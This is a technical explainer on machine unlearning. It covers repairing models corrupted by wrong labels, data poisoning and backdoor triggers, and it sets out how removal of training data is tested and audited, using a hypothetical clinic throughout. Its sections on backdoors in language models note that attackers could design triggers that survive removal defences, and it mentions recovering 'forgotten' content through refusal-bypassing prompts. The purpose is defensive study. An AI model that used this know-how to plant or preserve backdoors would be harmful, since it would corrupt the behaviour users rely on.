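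Suppose 100 of the clinic's photographs have random wrong labels and the clinic finds 90 of them. After retraining, the model may memorize the 10 remaining mistakes, but they won't do much damage beyond those photographs. If the 100 photographs contain a trigger mark instead, the 10 that remain may be enough to teach the model to misdiagnose any photograph with that mark, including those of future patients.

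Regularity also affects where a model stores the corruption. Schoepf and colleagues found that example-tied dropout, a training method much like Memorization Sinks, removes random mistakes but leaves a trigger in place. Because the trigger appears in many images, the network stores it in the shared neurons, as it would any other concept, such as a stop sign.

Potion, a refinement of SSD, has the opposite weakness. It alters more and more weights until the trigger stops working. This works well when the corruption is stored in a few places, but with random mistakes it has to alter so many weights that it ruins the model.

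### REM: giving the corruption somewhere else to go

Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to work at any level of regularity, no matter what share of the corrupted points is known. It starts from an ordinary trained model and needs all the training data.

1. The developer adds new neurons with random weights to the network.
2. Using only the corrupted points they have found, the developer trains the original neurons to stop giving the wrong labels. This step uses negative preference optimization, the gentler relative of gradient ascent. It leaves out the retain set, which may contain more corrupted points, and so the model loses some accuracy.
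3. The developer restores that accuracy by training on all the data, including the corrupted points. Every image uses all the original neurons and some of the new ones. The known corrupted images all use the same new neurons, while each of the other images uses its own random selection. Throughout this step, the developer keeps pushing the original neurons away from the known wrong labels.
4. The developer deletes the new neurons.

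In the third step, the model has to fit the wrong labels, and the easiest way is through the new neurons that the known corrupted images share, so those neurons come to carry the corruption. The neurons randomly selected for the undiscovered corrupted images partly overlap with the shared ones, and Schoepf and colleagues suggest that more overlap might make the method work better.

In a test on a trigger with half of the corrupted images known, the network gave the attacker's label for 99% of the corrupted images before the repair and about 10% afterwards, which is chance level for ten classes.

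For the main comparison, they corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each of the three ways and revealed between 10% and 100% of them. These are averages over all 30 combinations:

| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | New clean images classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 35% | 90% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 54% | 90% |
| SCRUB | 47% | 91% |
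| Potion | 49% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 64% | 87% |
| Negative preference optimization | 65% | 88% |
| REM | 81% | 91% |

The averages obscure large differences. Retraining does well when the developer knows every corrupted image, and Potion does well on triggers. REM doesn't break down suddenly as those methods can, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption they have or how much of it they have found.

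The size of REM's lead depends on the setting. The table is for half-size networks. In full-size networks, which memorize more wrong labels, REM corrected 65% of the corrupted images and retraining corrected 44%. On photographs of house numbers, with a different type of network, REM corrected 85% and gradient ascent 80%. All these tests used image classifiers, so it is less certain how well REM would work on the clinic's letters.

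### Repair without the training data

A hospital that bought the clinic's finished model would have neither the corrupted photographs nor the rest of the training data. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this case. The hospital needs to know the type of corruption, for example from incident reports. It then collects its own photographs and corrupts them in the same way.

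The first step makes the model worse. The hospital briefly trains it on the newly corrupted photographs, which strengthens the unwanted behaviour, and records how each weight changes. It then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{\text{worse}}$ for the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the correction. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and $\alpha$ is 2, the repaired weight is $0.50 - 2 \times 0.08 = 0.34$. To disable a trigger, the hospital uses the smallest $\alpha$ at which the trigger works on at most 1% of its test photographs.

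In tests on image classifiers, this nearly eliminated triggers with little loss of accuracy. It also recovered much of the accuracy that models had lost because of wrong labels. The second result is more surprising, because a model memorizes random mistakes one at a time and the new photographs contain none of the original mistakes. Mozafari and colleagues attribute this recovery to a direction in the weights that the two sets of mistakes roughly share. The method cannot help with corruption that nobody has noticed.

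### Failure even when every poisoned point is known

Removal can fail even when every poisoned sample has been found. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight removal methods that were given every poisoned sample. None removed the effects of all the attacks.

They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. They limited each method to 10% of the original training's computation, because they considered a removal method worthwhile only if it took much less computation than retraining.

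| Attack | What it does to the trained model | Result of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indiscriminate (images) | Lowers accuracy on all images | Further training on the clean data repaired most of the damage |
| Targeted (images) | Causes errors on particular images that the attacker chose | Gradient ascent reduced the effect, but no method removed it |
| Trigger word (reviews) | Causes a wrong verdict on reviews containing a chosen word | No method removed it |
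| Random noise (images and reviews) | Leaves accuracy about the same but leaves a measurable trace in the model | Some methods reduced the trace, but none removed it in both models |

The indiscriminate attack, with 1,250 poisoned images, reduced accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same approach usually failed against targeted attacks, although overall accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent had helped against the targeted attack on images, but after the indiscriminate attack it reduced the model's accuracy to chance. It also did not help GPT-2 in the same way. A developer can't assume that a method that worked against one attack will work against another.

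The noise attack tests influence removal more than harm removal. The noise does not noticeably affect the model's answers, so a developer who only wants to stop errors could ignore the trace it leaves. The failures on targeted attacks and trigger words matter for harm removal, because the model keeps making the errors the attacker wanted.

SSD, which succeeded against a trigger, was also one of the eight methods. The difference in results may come from the attacks used, since Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD on images with subtler attacks than a visible pattern that always comes with the same label. SSD depends on the corruption being concentrated in a few weights, which may not hold for those attacks.

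Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. First, poisoned samples move a model's weights much further than the same number of ordinary samples do, so 10% of the original computation may not be enough to move them back. Second, poisoned samples move the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the one in which clean data move them, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change. A method has to use the poisoned samples themselves. The researchers found support for both explanations in simple linear models, which are easier to analyse than full networks.

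Retraining without the poisoned samples removes their effects, so a clinic that has found them all and has a small model should retrain it. For larger models, Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that existing methods for removing these effects are not yet "ready for prime time", and they kept that judgement in a January 2026 revision.

*MUBox* (2025) also gave removal methods all the poisoned data and found that their success varied considerably with the attack and the setting. For instance, one method preserved a classifier's accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000.

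### Results from 2026

*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) supports the warning about quick repairs. It studied a model that several participants train together without pooling their data. One malicious participant planted a trigger that worked 84% of the time. A fast removal method took about 4 seconds and reduced this to 71%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A slow reference method reduced it to 10% but took 31 minutes. The paper recommends using the fast method first and retraining afterward. With the trigger still working so often after the fast method, a clinic could not call its model harmless in the meantime.

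Some results for language models are more encouraging. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) finds poisoned samples in the training data of a text-summarization model, then applies gradient ascent to them. The method takes small steps, stops after at most 50, and returns to an earlier version of the model if the quality of ordinary summaries falls below 95% of the original score. Quality fell by less than 0.006 on a standard measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Gradient ascent therefore need not ruin a model, though a developer still has to check separately that the poisoned behaviour has stopped.

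Two other papers suggest that a developer may be able to remove a trigger without finding any of the points that planted it. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that adding auxiliary data to a language model and then removing it also eliminates existing backdoors. Removing the data by gradient ascent eliminated the backdoors but made the model less useful, while removing it by rotating the model's internal representations of the auxiliary samples kept the model useful.

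*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise finds that removing one backdoor from a language model can suppress others. It proposes that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, so that the removal also suppresses any that an attacker has planted. If this proves reliable, it would solve the problem of partial discovery for some triggers. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew about the defence could design a trigger that survives the removal because it affects the model's internal activity very differently from the developers' triggers.

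## Testing whether each goal was met

The clinic now needs to know whether the repair worked. To check influence removal, it compares the repaired model with others trained without the 100 letters. To check identifiability removal, it tries to recover the letters or single them out. To check harm removal, it measures the model's accuracy on the questions that the wrong letters affected.

No single score can replace these checks. *MUBox* tested 23 removal methods on image classifiers in six situations, such as removing a whole class or removing the points the model had fitted best. Even methods that had won competitions performed inconsistently across the six, and none of the 11 measures covered effectiveness, efficiency and accuracy together.

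### Comparing with retrained models

Models trained on the same data with different random seeds give slightly different answers, so the clinic needs more than one retrained model. It could train ten models on the 9,900 retained letters and another ten on all 10,000, then apply the removal method to each of the second ten. It would then ask all 20 models the same questions and compare the two sets of answers. Suppose the retrained models assign the recorded answer for one letter a probability between 0.10 and 0.22. A repaired model fits that range if it assigns 0.15, but not if it assigns 0.60 or 0.001.

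Comparing the weights directly is less useful. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that two networks can compute exactly the same function with their neurons in a different order, which puts their weights far apart. Nobody knows how close the weights would need to be, either.

Many studies instead report accuracy on the forget set and treat a low figure as success. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) show why this is wrong in *The Unseen Threat*. They removed half of the images in one class of CIFAR-10. Models retrained without those images still classified 90.5% of them correctly, because they had learned the class from the other half. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the removed images to 38.6%, and selective synaptic dampening (SSD) reduced it to 33.6%. These two methods had the lowest accuracy on the forget set and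 were the furthest from the retrained models. They also did worse on new images. SCRUB came much closer to the retrained models, with 87.6% accuracy on the forget set.

A fixed target for membership inference can mislead in the same way. Hsu and colleagues trained a simple test to tell training images from unseen ones by the model's confidence. When they applied it to models retrained without the removed images, it labelled 77.5% of those images as training data. Even these reference models would therefore have missed a target near zero.

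### The forget-quality test in TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark for language models in which the reference model takes little computation to produce. They had GPT-4 invent 200 fictional authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so that no existing model would know the facts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 questions and then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

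For each question $q$ about a removed author, the benchmark computes a truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}{P(c \mid q)^{1/|c|}}$$

Here $c$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and $W$ is a set of five wrong answers written in the same style. $P$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact wording of the original answer unusually likely. If the length-corrected probabilities are 0.40 for the right answer and 0.10 on average for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.25. A model with no information about the answer would have a ratio of about 1.

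The tester compares the ratios from the repaired model with those from the reference using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. It was 0.90 when they compared two models trained on the same data, and about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when they compared a model trained with the marked authors to one trained without them.

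None of the four removal methods tested reached a forget quality of 0.05 when removing two authors. With more authors to remove, some runs reached a high forget quality, but their models were unusable. Some produced gibberish after only two passes through the data.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions can easily miss a real one. Suppose the largest gap between the two distributions is 0.2. With the 40 questions about two authors, the p-value would be about 0.4, which looks like success, but with the 400 questions about 20 authors it would be below one in a million. The clinic should therefore report the size of the gap and the number of questions along with the p-value. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) adds that forget quality depends strongly on whether the tester scores the original answers or paraphrases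 of them.

TOFU also measures what else the model lost, using questions about real authors, world facts and the remaining invented authors. It combines nine scores using their harmonic mean, so a single very low score sharply lowers the result. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.71 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Yoon and colleagues found several later studies that left out the benchmark's retrained reference model and judged removal by whether the tested model failed to reproduce the answers. A model that refuses every question about the removed authors scores very well on that measure.

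### Which parts of MUSE use a retrained model

*MUSE* (2024) tests whether methods for removing news articles and books from language models meet six requirements. The model should not reproduce the marked text, answer questions about it or reveal that it was in the training data. The model should keep its performance on the retain set, and the method should still work for larger forget sets and repeated removal requests.

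Only the check on revealing training data compares the repaired model with a retrained one. The tests of reproduction and knowledge measure how much the model's output overlaps with the true text, and always treat less overlap as better. This is the wrong target for influence removal, because a retrained model may answer some of the questions from other sources. The reproduction test is useful for identifiability removal, but the knowledge test may penalise general information that the clinic has decided to keep. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that a method need not satisfy every MUSE criterion, and that the choice of criteria depends on the problem.

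The privacy check uses a membership test based on how likely the model finds each text. Its result is an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random marked text as more typical of training data than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. The benchmark then reports

$$\text{PrivLeak} = 100 \times \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{repaired}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

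Only a score near zero is good. If the AUC is 0.60 for the repaired model and 0.50 for the retrained one, the score is 20. If the repaired model's AUC is 0.40 instead, the score is −20, and the marked texts stand out because the model assigns them a lower probability than texts it wasn't trained on.

*GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 on the news articles for its own method, and more than 100 for negative preference optimization and for a version of gradient ascent that also trains on retained text. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying membership test can give quite different results depending on which texts the tester samples. The clinic should repeat the test on several samples before relying on a small difference.

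### Testing each point separately

Most membership tests apply one rule to every point, such as treating any point with a loss below a fixed threshold as training data. Hayes and colleagues call these population tests. They don't account for some points being harder than others. A loss that is ordinary for a routine letter may be suspiciously low for a strange one.

Their per-example test, U-LiRA, builds a separate rule for each point. For one of the clinic's letters it would work like this:

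1. The tester trains many models on random samples of letters that include this letter, then removes it from each of them.
2. The tester trains many other models that never saw the letter.
3. For each group, the tester records how much probability the models give to the letter's recorded answer, and fits a bell curve to the results.
4. The tester puts the same question to the model under test and works out which of the two curves makes its answer more likely.

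If removal works perfectly, the two curves coincide and the tester can only guess.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and removed 40 different sets of 200 images from each model, producing 10,240 repaired models per removal method. Before removal, a population test and U-LiRA were each right about 78% of the time. After removal with the best methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, which makes those methods look nearly safe, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population test's.

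They found a similar difference with a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, which contained random strings, private facts such as a person's salary, and false or harmful answers. The model memorized all 300. They then used two simple methods to try to remove one group at a time, and U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for every group except the random strings. With one of the methods, the strings were hardest to identify after two passes of removal. By the tenth pass they were as easy to identify as before, because the model had begun to assign them abnormally low probabilities.

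An attack also gives a lower limit on the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of influence removal. Suppose a test labels as "removed" 6% of the models that removed a letter and 1% of the models that never saw it. With $\delta$ at zero, the definition requires $0.06 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.01$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 6$, or about 1.8. The test's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of model, is only 52.5%. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues therefore want testers to report how an attack performs when it produces very few false positives, as they explain in *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The 2023 NeurIPS contest estimated $\varepsilon$ for each marked point and averaged the estimates. Grimes and colleagues keep the estimates separate so that the worst ones stay visible.

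A failed attack does not set an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, because a better attack might succeed. Few developers can run the removal thousands of times, so Grimes and colleagues recommend a version of the per-example test that needs only one run. It is weaker than the full version but much stronger than the usual population test.

### Slightly altered inputs

A repaired model can match the retrained reference on the marked points and still differ from it close by. Hsu and colleagues, in their January 2026 study, measured this with a ratio they call residual knowledge:

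$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

Here $x$ is a removed image with the correct label $y$, and $x'$ is a copy with a small random alteration of size at most $\tau$. The repaired model is $m$, and the retrained model is $a$. If the repaired model labels 90 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model labels 60 correctly, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the repaired model still retains information about the image.

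When the removed CIFAR-10 images were altered by about 0.03, too little for a person to notice, more than 7% of them showed residual knowledge. Further training on the retain set left about as much residual knowledge as the original model had. Gradient ascent and SSD had ratios below 1 even on unaltered images, so they had overshot the reference. On a smaller dataset, one method came within about 3 percentage points of retraining on the usual measures, but its ratio stayed above 1, a difference those measures did not detect.

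Hsu and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs, that a guarantee with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero cannot rule out such disagreements. In their example, a customer leaves a face-recognition payment system. If the repaired model still accepts slightly altered photos of the customer, someone else might use one to pay.

Two retrained models with different seeds can also disagree on altered inputs, so a tester should compute the same ratio between pairs of retrained models and treat only values outside that range as a concern. The study covers image classifiers, and how to extend it to text is an open problem. As a rough equivalent, the clinic could change the age in a marked letter or reword a sentence, then check whether its model recognises the result more often than retrained models do.

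### When nobody can train a reference

If the clinic can't repeat even the fine-tuning, it needs a substitute for the reference. It could use the version saved before the marked letters were added, but that version also lacks everything the model learned from other data afterwards. Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller-scale study as another option, so the clinic could train much smaller models with and without the marked letters. Small models memorize less, so this would probably understate the letters' influence on the large model.

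TOFU suggests a way to test the removal method, though not its result on the real letters. The clinic could fine-tune its model on invented letters, remove their influence with the method it plans to use, and compare the resulting model with the one it started from. If the method fails on invented letters, the clinic has no reason to trust it on real ones. Success would be weaker evidence, because the real letters may be harder to remove than invented ones the model learned last and briefly.

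A developer who has no reference to compare against can still report what the model no longer does. Two well-known benchmarks take this approach. RWKU tests whether a model stops revealing real-world facts, even under hostile questioning, and WMDP tests whether it gets worse at questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Yoon and colleagues classify both as tests of suppression. They also recommend testing derived capabilities on new tasks and, if the forget set contains poison, checking directly for the poisoned behaviour.

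### Extraction rates

Testing identifiability removal does not require a retrained model. To measure extraction, the clinic gives its model the opening of each marked letter and counts how many continuations match the original text. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar test in MUSE, which scores how much the texts overlap instead of counting matches. A count suits the clinic better, because an average overlap of 10% could mean that every letter shares a few stock phrases with the output, or that one letter in ten was reproduced in full. The clinic should run the same test on letters the model has never seen, to find out how much of a letter can be guessed without having seen it.

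Whether a test recovers a passage depends on how the tester samples from the model and how many times. Suppose a model gives 24 of a passage's 25 tokens a probability of 0.95 each, but at the remaining position it gives the true token 0.3 and another token 0.5. A test that always takes the most likely token will never produce the passage. A test that samples tokens according to their probabilities will produce it $0.95^{24} \times 0.3$, or about 9%, of the time, so an attacker who tries 50 times has a 99% chance of getting it at least once. Maini and colleagues call a similar case an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's chosen answer changes but the probability of the true one stays the same. Someone with the weights can calculate the true answer's probability directly.

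Yoon and colleagues list other ways testers have recovered supposedly forgotten content, including rewording the question, asking in another language and using prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Even rounding the weights to save memory, which many people do before running a model, has brought such content back.

Testing only for an exact match is also too narrow, because it misses information that the model rewords. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a 2025 finding that gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, which lower the probability of the marked wording, shift some of that probability to paraphrases. The model then stops producing the marked sentence but gives the same information in other words.

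### Membership inference against comparable letters

For a membership test, the clinic needs unseen letters that resemble the marked ones as closely as possible, about the same disease and from the same period and department. Otherwise the test may detect differences in subject matter rather than whether the model was trained on the marked letters.

Suppose the clinic compared its 100 marked letters with unseen routine letters, using the retrained reference model, which was trained on neither group. The model is wrong on 38% of the marked rare-disease letters and 6% of the routine ones. A tester who guesses "marked" whenever the model is wrong would be right about 38% of the marked letters and 94% of the others, an accuracy of 66%. The difficulty of the disease alone produces this result, which could be mistaken for a serious leak.

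Small samples also make the test score unreliable. With 100 marked and 100 unseen letters, random guessing will often score anywhere from 43% to 57%, so the clinic cannot treat 55% as a leak or 50% as proof of safety without repeating the test on models trained with other seeds.

A few people can also be completely exposed even when the average is near 50%. Hayes and colleagues found uneven results with every removal method they tested. Most removed images became harder to identify, but some became easier. Removal could also harm people who had not requested it. With NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set, nearly 70% of the retained images became easier to identify.

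A patient's exposure can also depend on the random seed of the model the clinic releases. For one removed image, U-LiRA's average confidence that the image had been in training was above 90%, yet the test missed it in 10 of 100 repaired models that differed only in the order of their training data.

Hayes and colleagues tried to design a removal method that would defeat U-LiRA by leaving each point alone once its likelihood under the model fell to that of an unseen point. The method failed because removing the remaining points kept lowering the likelihood of the points already left alone, and U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

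Each of these figures depends on what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. U-LiRA's attacker knows the training procedure and can train similar models on similar data, which Hayes and colleagues concede may be unrealistic in most settings. They use it because testing against a weak attacker gives false reassurance. The clinic should therefore report what access its tester had, including any earlier copy of the model, and what the tester already knew about each letter.

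### Looking for traces inside the model

Two 2026 studies of image classifiers looked in the models' internal activity for information that was supposed to be forgotten, since it could remain there even if the models' answers no longer showed it.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 methods, including retraining. They took a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then removed the whole bird class. After the removal, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They picked the 20 features most specific to birds. While the altered network processed a picture of a bird, they pushed those features strongly towards their values in the original network and let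 the remaining layers compute the output. If the network recognised the bird again, they concluded that the method had only suppressed the class.

| Method | Birds recognised after removal | Birds recognised after restoring features (three layers tested) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning again without birds | 0% | 95.7% to 99.6% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6% | 100% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 2.2% to 48.3% |
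| EU-k (resetting some layers and retraining them) | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows a limit of the test as a measure of influence removal. In that row, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained network on the other nine classes, so the CIFAR-10 birds had no influence on it. The network still failed the test, almost certainly because it had learned about birds from ImageNet-21K. EU-k passed, and so differed from the retrained reference. The test also introduces some of what it is meant to detect, because the restored values come from the original network and Jang and colleagues amplified the correction tenfold.

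Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used a simpler tool called a linear probe. They trained a new linear classifier on the features that a repaired network computes just before its final layer. For many leading methods, the probe recovered nearly the original accuracy on the removed data. The methods had mostly misaligned the final layer with the features below it. Gao and colleagues also showed that adjusting only the final layer can bring accuracy on the removed data close to zero while keeping accuracy on the rest, so a method can pass an output test without changing the features. A probe needs the same control as Jang and colleagues' test, because it might do well on a retrained network too.

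Both results matter most to a developer who wants to remove a whole concept. Identifiability removal allows the clinic's model to keep general features of the disease. The relevant probe for the clinic would use the model's internal activity to try to tell marked letters from comparable unseen ones. The clinic would train the probe on half of each group and test it on the other half.

### Further training as a test

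If information in a model has only been suppressed, a little more training can bring it back. Hsu and colleagues measured this as relearning time, the number of passes through the data before a model's loss on the removed images returned to within 5% of the original model's. The retrained CIFAR-10 models took about 17 passes. NegGrad+ looked almost as good as retraining on accuracy and membership tests, but relearned the images in one pass, which suggests that much of the information was still there. SCRUB also differed from the retrained models. It needed more than 30 passes, so it had become harder to train on those images than a model that had never been trained on them.

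The clinic can adapt the test to identifiability. It should train the model briefly on other medical text, or on half of the marked letters, and then try to extract marked letters left out of that training, since recovering a letter the model had just been trained on would prove nothing. Yoon and colleagues recommend giving the retrained reference the same extra training. If the letters can be extracted from the repaired model but not from the reference, they were still in the weights. Gao and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally bring back removed concepts, so a hospital that adapts the clinic's model to its own patients might revive the letters without knowing it.

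### Four models for the clinic

The figures in this table are invented. The tester has access to the model's weights in the first two tests, and the membership test uses comparable letters that the model was not trained on.

| Model | Letters recovered word for word, out of 100 | Membership-test accuracy | Accuracy on new rare-disease patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 30 | 85% | 80% |
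| Retrained reference | 1 | 50% | 62% |
| Model made unrecoverable | 1 | 51% | 77% |
| Original model behind an output filter | 30 | 85% | 80% |

The original model meets neither goal. The retrained reference model achieves influence removal by definition. One letter was still recovered from it, which must come from copies or fragments in the retain set, so even this model would not satisfy a guarantee that no letter can be recovered.

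The third model exposes the letters about as little as the reference does, so on these tests it comes as close to identifiability removal as the reference. The clinic should check that the one recovered letter is the same in both models, and run per-letter tests in case a patient is still exposed despite the 51% result. The model does not achieve influence removal. Its 77% accuracy is well above the 57% to 67% from single runs of the reference, and the marked letters are the only source of that difference. The clinic would need several hundred new patients to measure the difference well, because with 100 patients each accuracy figure could be off by 8 to 10 points in either direction.

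The fourth model has the same weights as the first, so every figure is the same, and anyone who obtains the weights recovers 30 letters. An ordinary user who can only ask questions through the filter would recover 0. A clinic that reported only the filtered test could make the fourth model look safer than the third.

None of the columns measures harm removal. If some of the letters gave a false dosage, the clinic would need another column for how often each model repeats it.

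Patients make requests at different times, so the clinic should also fill in the table again after each batch. Grimes and colleagues removed successive 1% portions of CIFAR-10 from a single model. One method soon reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while others kept it steady or improved it. A test after the first round would not have shown how much the methods' results would eventually differ.

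### Whether an outsider can verify a removal

An outsider can prove some failures. If the model reproduces a patient's letter word for word, the letter is recoverable, even if the clinic says otherwise. This does not prove that the clinic left the letter in the training data, since a copy may have remained in another person's file. If the model does not reproduce the letter, a more determined attacker might still extract it.

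Influence removal is harder to verify because, as with the two clinics' cut-offs, different datasets can yield the same model. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 how this can happen with a neural network's weights. Training usually proceeds in small batches, and each step depends only on the average of the changes that the batch's examples would make. Suppose a marked letter and another letter would each move a certain weight by 5. Two retained letters that would move it by 4 and 6 produce the same step, because their average is also 5. A developer who had trained on the marked letter could therefore present a training record that lists the two retained letters instead, and following that record would produce the same weights. Maini and colleagues cite the paper for the conclusion that in some cases nobody can audit removal even with the model's full training history.

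The developer could even do nothing and claim that the model already counts as one trained without the letter. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that removal is a property of the procedure the developer ran. Hayes and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiments, in which no single stopping point protected every example.

An auditor therefore has to check the procedure. The most direct way is to be present before training starts, confirm that the marked letters are gone from the dataset, make a fixed copy of what remains, and either watch the clinic train on that copy or repeat the training independently. The auditor must then confirm that the clinic uses the resulting model. For an approximate method, the auditor also needs working code to repeat the tests, and this is often missing. *MUBox* reviewed 49 papers on removal from image classifiers and found that 57% had released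 their code, and fewer than half of those gave full instructions for running it.
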